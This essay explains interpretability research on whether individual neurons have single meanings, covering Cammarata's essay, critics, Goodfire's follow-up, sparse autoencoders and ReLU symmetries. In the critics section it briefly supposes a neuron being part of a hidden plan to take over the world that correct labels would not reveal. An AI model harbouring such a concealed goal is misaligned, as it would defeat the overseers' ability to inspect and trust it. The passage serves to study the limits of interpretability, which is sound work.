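The superposition and accident explanations both rest on the assumption that cats and cars are unrelated for the network. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability start-up Goodfire published on 15 October 2026. In it, he rejects an account he helped establish as a co-author of the 2020 paper on 4e:55.

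Cammarata looked again at the pictures that activate 4e:55 and saw that they share a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases are better evidence for the V shape, because the cats and cars alone give no reason to expect a response to pool tables. However, the neuron's original description also included cats' legs, which fit a V less obviously.

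*I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage that says 4e:55 is "not a cat and car neuron" but a V-shape neuron. Cammarata softened this claim in a revision on 30 October, which made clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V as their common feature, as HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports. If the neuron detected only the shape, a V made of flames should activate it as much as an equally clear V in a cat's face. If it detects cats and cars partly for other reasons, the V may explain why they came to share a neuron but not be everything the neuron represents.

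Cammarata also went back to the 2020 paper's main example of superposition, in which a car feature in one layer seemed to spread over several dog neurons in the next, as if the network were storing it where there was room. Storing features in overlapping directions only helps a network if later neurons can separate them. Cammarata now says that no later neurons recover the car feature, and knows of no other published example with the right structure. This is a more serious challenge to superposition than the V shape.

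Early researchers could interpret almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, which Cammarata blames on the network's design. After retraining the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design features that help deep layers learn, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons led to superposition, we would expect the smaller versions to have more neurons that combine cars with unrelated things. The result depends on one researcher's judgement of what is easy to interpret, and that researcher knew which outcome would support the essay.

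### How a neuron could acquire several meanings

Cammarata calls what happens instead recursive generalisation. As a neuron develops during training, it takes on new cases that resemble the ones it already covers, which can lead to further cases. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but following it through training would show how each meaning led to the next.

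In other cases, the inputs already have something in common, but it is hard for people to see. Thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. The addresses were in Base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. They contained words with "pr" when decoded, and so did the Bengali when translated.

"Pr" describes everything the "pr" neuron responds to, but no single description covers the "iy" neuron, because its earliest and latest meanings are linked only through "diy". If a chain like this counts as one meaning, it's hard to say what wouldn't, since a few intermediate steps can connect almost any two things. "V shape" seems to fall somewhere between the two. It covers most of the known cases, but Cammarata found it by looking for something that would cover them.

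Recursive generalisation would still make a network easier to study than superposition would, because knowing one of a neuron's meanings would help you find the others. Under superposition, you can infer almost nothing about a neuron's other meanings from the one you know.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata also gives figures for language models. The 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. A newer, preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, found that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, another 7% or so have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

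A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, explains. A ReLU neuron has only one pole, because its activation is never negative. In many recent language models, each neuron instead computes two weighted sums of its inputs, the gate g and the value u, and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g · sigmoid(g).

SiLU is roughly a smoothed ReLU. If g is strongly negative, the gate is closed and the activation is near zero. If g is positive, the gate is open and the activation has the same sign as u. Positive and negative activations push the rest of the network in opposite directions, so describing them separately is reasonable.

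But the share of poles with one main job can overstate the share of neurons with one main job. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons. Even those neurons could have two unrelated jobs, one at each pole.

The test has also changed. The 2023 score depended on GPT-4's descriptions, so a neuron with one clear meaning would fail if GPT-4 described it badly. The audit of Qwen3-32B tests whether the things that activate a pole belong together, allowing for small offshoots, so a pole can pass even if nobody could predict its activations accurately.

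Another difference is how many of the weaker activations are included. Cammarata says that including more of them tends to bring in related things. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata added the percentages only as a rough guide because early readers wanted a number, and says they depend on the thresholds chosen. Thezvi, who thinks the essay is a real advance, also says that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, although they are presented as a rise.

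A fairer comparison uses the same network. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata has also re-examined GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, too small to explain the gap between 1.7% and 70%. The neurons haven't changed since 2023, so the difference must come from better tools and a different standard. The two figures don't show how much each contributed, but scoring the new descriptions with the 2023 procedure could.

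### What the critics say

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Nanda thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Under a stricter standard, the "iy" neuron, for example, would not count as having a single meaning.

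Cammarata thinks that not much depends on where one draws that line, for example on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing or two, and that it matters more why they share a neuron. This is a fair answer to the question of whether networks combine things arbitrarily, but a weaker one if the 90% is supposed to show that neurons are easy to read, because that figure depends directly on where the line is drawn.

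Nanda also objects that even if we understand some of what a neuron does, it's hard to guarantee that we understand all of it. In Hindustan Times's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Correct labels for both neurons wouldn't reveal this, just as the label "both inputs are on" doesn't reveal how network A uses that neuron. Cammarata expects the problem to shrink as people map more of a network, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. But the essay presents the idea that this could be most of what interpretability needs as highly speculative.

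Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026). Hilton's figure is compatible with the 90%, because someone could have a sensible label for most neurons and still be able to explain almost none of what the network computes with them.

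### Goodfire's follow-up

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), whose five authors include Cammarata. The study examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few for each token.

Tigges and colleagues partly answer Nanda by changing the question. They accept that whether a neuron looks polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and what later neurons do with its output, rather than only comparing the texts that activate it. They then grouped its activations into "modes", so that the activations in each mode do the same job. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado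 also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The team says that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", a more modest conclusion than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

They also tested how much weak activations matter. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, and the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations can mostly be removed, a description that covers only the strong ones may be enough. This matters for the argument because the weak activations bring in the loosely related material.

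In the study, a model given a neuron's description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easy. A description as vague as "places in the western United States" would distinguish passages about Colorado from random ones quite well, even though it doesn't distinguish Colorado from Utah. In ordinary use, most of the model's predictions of activity could still be wrong. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the model wrongly predicts activity in 5% of the others. It would raise about 50 false alarms for one correct prediction of activity.

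In another, more demanding test, the team ablated a neuron, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then put in activations that another model had estimated token by token from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, though only for the neuron's strong activations. A description has to get both the timing and the strength of the activations roughly right to do that. The team also had a model write new texts from the descriptions, and some of these activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. So the descriptions capture something that drives the neurons, but texts written to match them can't show what else might activate the neurons.

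### Tests from outside the company

Goodfire has a stake in the answer, so it helps that others have tested related claims. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, several months before Cammarata's essay. They found that neurons in language models are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders, so studying neurons directly need not mean keeping track of many more parts. This removes one reason for avoiding neurons, though sparsity alone doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning.

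Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a neuron that is active both on a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of a Gospel (John's). In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. It looks polysemantic from the inputs alone, and an automatic description based on its activations didn't mention John.

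In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is the best independent support for Cammarata's view so far, but it doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact, so interpreting any one of them would give a relevant clue but wouldn't reveal the fact itself.

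The sparsity results hold up less well. The pseudonymous author inneratom-ai took the 2.9% rise in loss from the Goodfire study as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within it. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. Both are far above the 7.8% in Goodfire's test, which covered only one model and left untouched a further group of neurons active for every token. The number of neurons needed also rises about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, because the largest has many more neurons in total. So a larger model might have clearer neurons and still be harder to follow, since each prediction depends on more of them.

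Superposition could also occur somewhere other than the neurons. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer of neurons reads from the residual stream, a running list of numbers for the current token, and adds its results back to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained models use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs more compression and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors restricts this to models that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need compression.

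This could be compatible with the toy model, whose middle layer resembles the residual stream more than a layer of ReLU neurons in that it applies no activation function. Elhage and colleagues could then be right about how a model stores its features, and Cammarata could also be right that most individual neurons are interpretable.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results from changing or retraining a network. The table lists the results expected if each were the main cause of polysemantic neurons.

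| Test | Superposition | Accident at the start | Recursive generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train again from new random weights | Different things share a neuron | Different things share a neuron | Similar things share a neuron |
| Use far fewer neurons | More unrelated things share | More chance pairs | Each neuron covers a broader concept |
| Use far more neurons | Sharing largely disappears | Sharing becomes rarer but persists | Each neuron covers a narrower concept |
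| Follow one neuron through training | A new meaning need not resemble the old one | Both meanings are there from early on | Each new meaning grows out of an old one |

Retraining the network is the simplest of these tests, but its results need careful interpretation. The 12 arrangements of the pentagon are equally good only because its features are independent and equally important. Real features are neither, and those that almost never occur together can share a neuron with especially little interference. Superposition could therefore produce some of the same pairs in every run. It is more useful to check whether the features in a repeated pair resemble each other or just rarely occur together.

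Cammarata reports two tests for image networks, changing the number of neurons and following them through training, and both favoured recursive generalisation. Neither includes a check on the person who judges whether things are related. People are good at finding a common theme when they expect one. One could measure this by mixing the strongest examples from two randomly chosen neurons and presenting them to raters as if they came from a single neuron. If raters found "one main job" in half of these fake neurons, a score of 90% for real ones would be much less impressive.

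For a neuron such as 4e:55, someone could first write down the proposed meaning and then choose pictures that distinguish it from the alternatives. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should respond weakly to a round-faced cat and strongly to a V unrelated to animals or vehicles. If it detects cats and cars, the reverse should be true. If superposition is the explanation, some neuron in a later layer should combine 4e:55 with other neurons so that it responds to cats and not to cars, and ablating those other neurons should make the network confuse the two.

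## Single neurons or directions as the units of meaning

If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, some direction, or weighted combination of neurons, might respond to cats alone. With activations h1 to hn and weights v1 to vn, the measure of how active a direction is is the sum

v·h = v1·h1 + v2·h2 + … + vn·hn.

A single neuron is the direction in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. A layer of n neurons has infinitely many directions, so anyone who looks for meaning in single neurons needs a reason to think those n directions are special.

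In network B, we can interpret both neurons and directions. The neuron h1 stands for "only x1 is on" and h2 for "only x2 is on". The direction h1 + h2 stands for "exactly one input is on", and h1 − h2 shows which one. Either pair contains all the information in the layer, but the output depends only on h1 + h2. This is a reason to prefer that direction over the individual neurons if we want to know what the network uses.

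### The case against neurons

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued that meaning is in the whole space of a layer's activations and not in individual neurons. In a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, they found the images that most strongly activated each neuron they examined. They then picked random directions in the activation space and found the images whose activations had the largest dot product with each direction. In both networks, the images for a random direction had as much in common as the images for a neuron. For example, one neuron seemed to respond to a round stroke at the bottom of a digit, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left.

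Research on word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, supports the same view. *Toy Models of Superposition* cites the finding that if you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", you get roughly the vector for "queen". This would work just as well if you rotated all the vectors together, so it doesn't depend on each number in the list having its own meaning.

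The evidence from images is weaker than it looks, because Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and looked only at those with the strongest activations along each direction. Layers near the output tend to give similar images similar activations, so pictures of the digit 2 lie close together in activation space. If a random direction points towards them, most of the images with the strongest activations along it will be 2s. Almost any direction would therefore pass this test, whether or not the network uses it.

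The rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues was stricter, because it compared activations with labelled regions over a whole dataset. The 80% fall in matched concepts means the neurons in that layer matched concepts much better than random directions did. The experiment did not test well-chosen directions, which could match concepts better than the neurons.

### Why ReLU makes neurons special

There is also a theoretical reason to expect meaning in neurons. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the weighted sums before ReLU generally changes the function. The activations h after ReLU can be rotated without changing the output. If the rest of the network computes g(h), we can replace h with r = Qh, where Q is a rotation, and have the rest compute g(Qᵀr) instead, because Qᵀ undoes the rotation.

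In network B, the weighted sums are z = (x1 − x2, x2 − x1). The table shows what happens if we rotate by 45 degrees before or after ReLU.

| Inputs on | Weighted sums z | ReLU, then rotate | Rotate, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| x1 only | (1, −1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 0) |
| x2 only | (−1, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0) |
| Both | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If we rotate after ReLU, the next layer can still recover the answer by multiplying the second number by 1.41. Rotating before ReLU makes "x2 only" indistinguishable from "none", so no outgoing weights can give the right answers.

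A layer can apply a threshold only along its own axes, which are the neurons. This favours aligning useful distinctions with neurons during training, although nothing guarantees that each neuron will represent exactly one.

### Where no axis is special

This argument doesn't apply to the residual stream of a transformer, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Suppose a layer of neurons reads the list r through weights W and writes its results back through weights U. For any rotation Q, we can replace r with Qr, W with WQᵀ and U with QU, and the neurons still receive WQᵀQr = Wr. If we do the same for every other part that reads or writes the list, the whole model gives the same outputs. Transformers also rescale the list before reading it, but usually by its overall size, which rotation doesn't change.

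The design of the network therefore gives no reason to expect a single number in the residual stream to be more meaningful than any mixture of those numbers. The training algorithm might still favour some axes.

Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts of Llama 3.1 8B that could reproduce one of the model's behaviours. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the parts were neurons, measured just after the activation function, than when they were the numbers that the layer writes to the residual stream. To interpret the residual stream, researchers need a way to find good directions in it.

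### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another one. It rewrites each list of activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large set, called a dictionary. For a dictionary of m directions d1 to dm, it computes

encoding: f = ReLU(We(h − bd) + be)

decoding: ĥ = bd + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + fm·dm.

Training sets the encoding weights We, the biases bd and be, and the directions di. Each number fi measures how strongly direction di is present. Researchers call these learned units features, but they may not match anything the network itself represents, so "dictionary feature" is a safer name.

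The encoder needs ReLU and a bias for the same reason the pentagon model does. The encoder's directions overlap, so without a threshold they would respond to each other's features, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out.

Training minimises the average of

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + … + fm).

The squared difference ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error. The sum of the f's, multiplied by a constant λ, is the sparsity penalty. Each direction has length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the f's smaller.

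The pentagon, with five features in two neurons, shows what the penalty does. When only feature 1 is on, the activations are (1, 0). The autoencoder could represent this as 1·d1, or as 1.62·d2 + 1.62·d5, using the two neighbouring directions. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the f's add up to 1 in the first and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the description with a single feature.

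The sparsity penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how active a feature is. If the true activation is 1 and the estimate is f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. A larger λ gives sparser descriptions but less accurate reconstructions.

### An autoencoder for network A

Network A's hidden layer is simple enough to work out by hand what an autoencoder with two dictionary features would learn. The activations are (0, 0) when no input is on, (1, 0) when one is on, and (2, 1) when both are. For a very small λ, the best solution is

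f1 = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2), with direction d1 = (1, 0)

f2 = ReLU(2.24·h2), with direction d2 = (0.89, 0.45).

When one input is on, f1 is 1 and f2 is 0. When both are on, f1 is 0 and f2 is 2.24. The reconstruction is perfect in every case. If the dictionary contained the two neurons instead, the penalty for "both on" would be (2 + 1)λ = 3λ rather than 2.24λ.

The dictionary features have cleaner labels than the neurons. A feature for "exactly one input is on" replaces the counting neuron, which was active in three of the four cases. But the formula for this feature, h1 − 2·h2, is also the formula for network A's output. The autoencoder has done the network's last step itself, which makes the result look as if it were already in the hidden layer.

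Ablating the feature and ablating the neuron also give different results. Removing the "both on" feature changes the activations for that case to (0, 0) but leaves the output at 0, so the feature appears to do nothing. Ablating the "both on" neuron changes the output from 0 to 2. The dictionary describes which activation patterns occur, which need not match how the network calculates. Parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations, is one response to this problem.

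### A 512-neuron layer in a language model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations and studied one with 4,096 dictionary features most closely.

One of these features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when it is strongly active. Ablating the feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron matches the feature. The neuron that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature's direction gives noticeable weight to at least 27 neurons.

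The team chose this example because it was easy to check, so it is weak evidence about the other features. For a broader test, one author rated 162 neurons and dictionary features without knowing which were which. The ratings covered the full range of activations, not just the strongest examples. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning the rater could not even guess what they represented, and 12 for dictionary features, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

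That is a large difference, but 512 neurons is very few for a model of general text, so neurons in larger models might do better. All the ratings also came from one person.

To measure how much the dictionary missed, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. A dictionary with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. The small remainder may still be hard to explain, because each further improvement is likely to require adding more features than the last.

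### Different seeds and different sizes

If the dictionary features are the network's real units, they should reappear after retraining. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from different random weights, fitted a new autoencoder, and looked for counterparts to four features, including the one for Arabic. They found all four, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. But these were the same hand-picked examples, so the result doesn't show how many of the thousands of other features would recur.

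In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders with different random seeds share only some of their features. Both results can be correct if a few distinctive features appear every time and many others do not. One possible reason for the variation is that a layer represents more features than the dictionary can hold. Several selections of features may then give almost the same loss, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches.

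The number of features that represent a concept also depends on the size of the dictionary, an effect called feature splitting. In Bricken and colleagues' experiment, a dictionary of 512 features had one for Base64 text, a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third looked arbitrary at first, but the team found that it responded to Base64 strings that decode to ordinary text.

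The split between letters and digits reflects a real regularity in the model's text. The tokenizer joins two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. A feature for single digits therefore helps the model predict what comes next.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that small dictionaries summarise what large ones describe in detail, so there may be no need to find the right size. That is reasonable if the aim is a useful description, but less satisfactory if we want to know how many things the network represents, because the count depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

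### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether the usual scores would notice if the network had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on the residual stream of several versions of each:

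- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, in one version keeping the learned word vectors;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a control in which each token got a new random vector every time it occurred.

The autoencoders kept only the 32 strongest features for each token instead of using a sparsity penalty. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in new passages.

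In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Measures of reconstruction quality were often similar too. In the smallest models, the trained version had a clearer advantage in description scores.

The features differed, however. Most features in the randomised models responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. Such a feature can score well without any learning by the network, because a description like "the word 'nature'" is easy to get right.

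Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar when they shuffled their transformer's weights. The autoencoder found many single-token features, and the team could make little sense of the rest. Their evidence that trained features matter came from the effects of ablating and activating them, which were not used to train the autoencoder. A high description score cannot show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, though Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

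### Training a network to have readable neurons

Another option is to change the network so that its neurons are easier to interpret and no separate dictionary is needed. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but found that neurons could still be polysemantic.

They explain this with a model that has one on/off neuron and must predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. Each of four features, A to D, determines a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾·ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though there is no superposition.

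This depends on the loss usually used to train language models. Bricken and colleagues note that networks trained to minimise squared error need not have the same problem, and an example from astronomy fits this. Wu (2025), in *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*, trained a network to estimate from a photograph how rich a galaxy's gas is in heavy elements. The last hidden layer had 512 neurons, but only the four most active could contribute to each estimate.

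The estimate depended almost entirely on two neurons. One responded to red galaxies with bright cores, seen face-on, and raised the estimate. The other responded to blue discs seen edge-on and lowered it. With these two neurons alone, the typical error was 0.087 on a logarithmic scale, or about 22%. A standard network's error was 0.085, so the network with readable neurons was only slightly less accurate.

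A physical label for the second neuron could still mislead, because the network learned a bias in the survey along with the astrophysics. The survey's instruments collected more light from the outer regions of edge-on galaxies, where there are fewer heavy elements, so these galaxies can appear poorer in heavy elements than they are. The method also makes only one layer readable and doesn't explain how the earlier layers recognise a blue disc.

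### Human judgements and circuits

Two recent comparisons of neurons and dictionary features seem to disagree. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people for three experiments on image networks. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary feature, and nine contrasting images that did not. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time.

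The team built the dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like a sparse autoencoder, writes activations as weighted sums of directions, but allows no negative numbers in the directions or their weights. For each of 80 neurons per network, the team took the 300 images that activated it most, built a dictionary of ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and used the direction that was most often the strongest. The table gives the results for participants who passed the attention checks.

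| Experiment | Network | Participants | Dictionary features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 133 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| II | ResNet50 | 130 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| III | VGG16 | 129 | 81.5% | 77.1% |

In Experiments II and III, the team tried to correct a flaw in the task. If all the matching images showed fish and all the contrasting ones showed dogs, people could choose the fish without noticing what the neuron responded to. The team therefore picked contrasting images from similar categories, although they say this only partly solved the problem. Dictionary features had a clear advantage in all three experiments, and they affected the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did.

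But people also did well with neurons, and the task used only strongly activating images, which can mislead. Testing a third group of participants on random directions would have shown how much of the 76–85% comes from the task itself.

Arora and colleagues asked instead how many parts it takes to explain a behaviour. Their main test was whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses the right verb form, such as "are" and not "is" after "The parents". They estimated how much each neuron or dictionary feature contributed to the choice, kept the most important ones, and replaced all the others with their average activations. They then measured

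faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with nothing kept) / (preference of the full model − preference with nothing kept).

"Preference" is how much higher the model scores the right verb form than the wrong one. If it is 5 in the full model, 1 with nothing kept and 4 with only the circuit kept, the faithfulness is 0.75. About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and dictionary features did no better. This result depends partly on the method used to estimate the contributions. With an older method, circuits of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits of dictionary features.

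The neurons in a circuit can also be informative. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that mattered and picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions, including groups for "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state, but changing a group for "state" did not change the answer. The team acknowledges that 257 neurons is still a lot for one simple question.

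The two sets of results are compatible because a neuron can be important in a circuit without having a single meaning. A neuron that responds to cats and cars counts as one part of the circuit that recognises cars, and its response to cats doesn't make that circuit larger. But people looking for a common theme in the images that activate it most strongly will see both cats and cars. Network A can be described completely with either two neurons or two dictionary features, although the dictionary features have simpler labels.

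The networks differ too, so the advantage people showed with image networks might not carry over to Llama. The choice of unit also depends on its purpose. Neurons are a good starting point for tracing a calculation through the layers where they exist, and they avoid the errors an autoencoder introduces. Directions are better when one neuron's label would have to cover several unrelated things, and they are the only option in the residual stream.

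### Features that curve

Some features may not correspond to a single neuron or a single direction. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* cites studies in which language models represent the months of the year as a loop, which needs at least two dimensions. If the months are spaced evenly around a circle, with January at 0 degrees, a month at angle θ has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). February, at 30 degrees, has the same first coordinate as December, at 330 degrees (0.87), and the same second coordinate as June, at 150 degrees (0.5). We therefore need both coordinates to identify February.

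A sparse autoencoder can still describe the circle by giving each month its own feature. The January feature, for example, could measure how far the activations point towards January and subtract 0.9, which gives a positive result only for January. Each of the twelve features would have a perfect label, but a list of the labels would not show that the months form a cycle.

Goodfire found a similar case in a language model that represents word endings by sound. Rhymes for "-ore" lie along a curve, from perfect ones such as "door" to poor ones such as "wire". The autoencoder features that reconstruct the curve had labels such as "words beginning with 'Hor'" and "the word 'correlation'", and none of the 23 labels was about rhyme.

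The shape matters for changing a network's behaviour as well as describing it. Goodfire trained a small model to predict images of a car in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car formed a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills, but when they moved them in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled or the car jumped. On the circle of months, a straight line from January to July passes through the centre, which doesn't correspond to any month.

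These are the company's own examples, and the car model is deliberately simple. We can't tell from them how many features in a large model are curved. Dictionaries can still be useful, because someone could find the order of the twelve months by checking the angles between their directions.

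## Overparametrisation and the many networks that fit the same data

Networks A and B give the same four answers with quite different neurons. One reason is that each has nine weights and biases, while the task has only four examples. A network is overparametrised if it has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit its training data. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, describe modern networks as generally highly overparametrised and add that a network seems to need this surplus to do well on new data.

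The surplus parameters allow two kinds of change to the weights. Some changes leave the output the same for every possible input, so the old and new settings are functionally equivalent. Others, such as replacing A with B, leave the output the same for the training examples but alter it for some other inputs.

### Different weights, same function

The simplest way to change the weights without changing the function is to reorder the neurons in a hidden layer and move their weights with them. The order is only a numbering, so every neuron keeps its behaviour and its label. Network A has 2 possible orders, while a layer of 512 neurons has 512! possible orders, a number with 1,167 digits.

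We can also rescale any ReLU neuron, as in the earlier example where the −2 in network A became −1. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies the activation by c, and dividing the outgoing weights by c keeps the network's output the same. The neuron still responds to the same inputs.

Suppose network A had two copies of its counting neuron, with outgoing weights v1 and v2. The output depends only on the sum of these weights, which must be 1. If v1 is 0, ablating the first copy has no effect. If v1 is 1, ablating it has the same effect as ablating the original neuron. If v1 is 100 and v2 is −99, ablating it changes the output by 100 times the count. The label "number of inputs on" fits both copies in all three cases, but the importance of each copy is arbitrary because it depends on how the weight is split between them.

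A dead neuron, which is never active for any input the network can receive, can have any outgoing weights without changing the network's output. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe a related case in deeper networks. If two connected neurons in neighbouring layers are never active together, the weight between them has no effect, because at least one of them always outputs zero.

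So far, a neuron that does anything has kept its label. But there is one more way to change the weights, and it can turn a label into its opposite. It comes from the identity

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z,

which holds because one of the two terms is always zero. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that in networks with one hidden layer, this identity is the only source of symmetries besides the straightforward ones. It lets us replace a neuron with its mirror image, which is active on the other side of the threshold, as long as something else in the network supplies the missing z.

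In network A, the counting neuron can supply it. When neither input is negative, ReLU(x1 + x2) is simply x1 + x2, and we can rewrite network A as

Network A′: output = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(1 − x1 − x2).

| Inputs on | Counting neuron in A and A′ | Other neuron in A | Other neuron in A′ | Output of A and A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

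A and A′ have the same output for all non-negative inputs, including those between 0 and 1. Yet A has a neuron for "both inputs are on" where A′ has one for "neither input is on". Their outputs can differ only when an input is negative. For example, for x1 = −1 and x2 = 0, A gives 0 and A′ gives −2.

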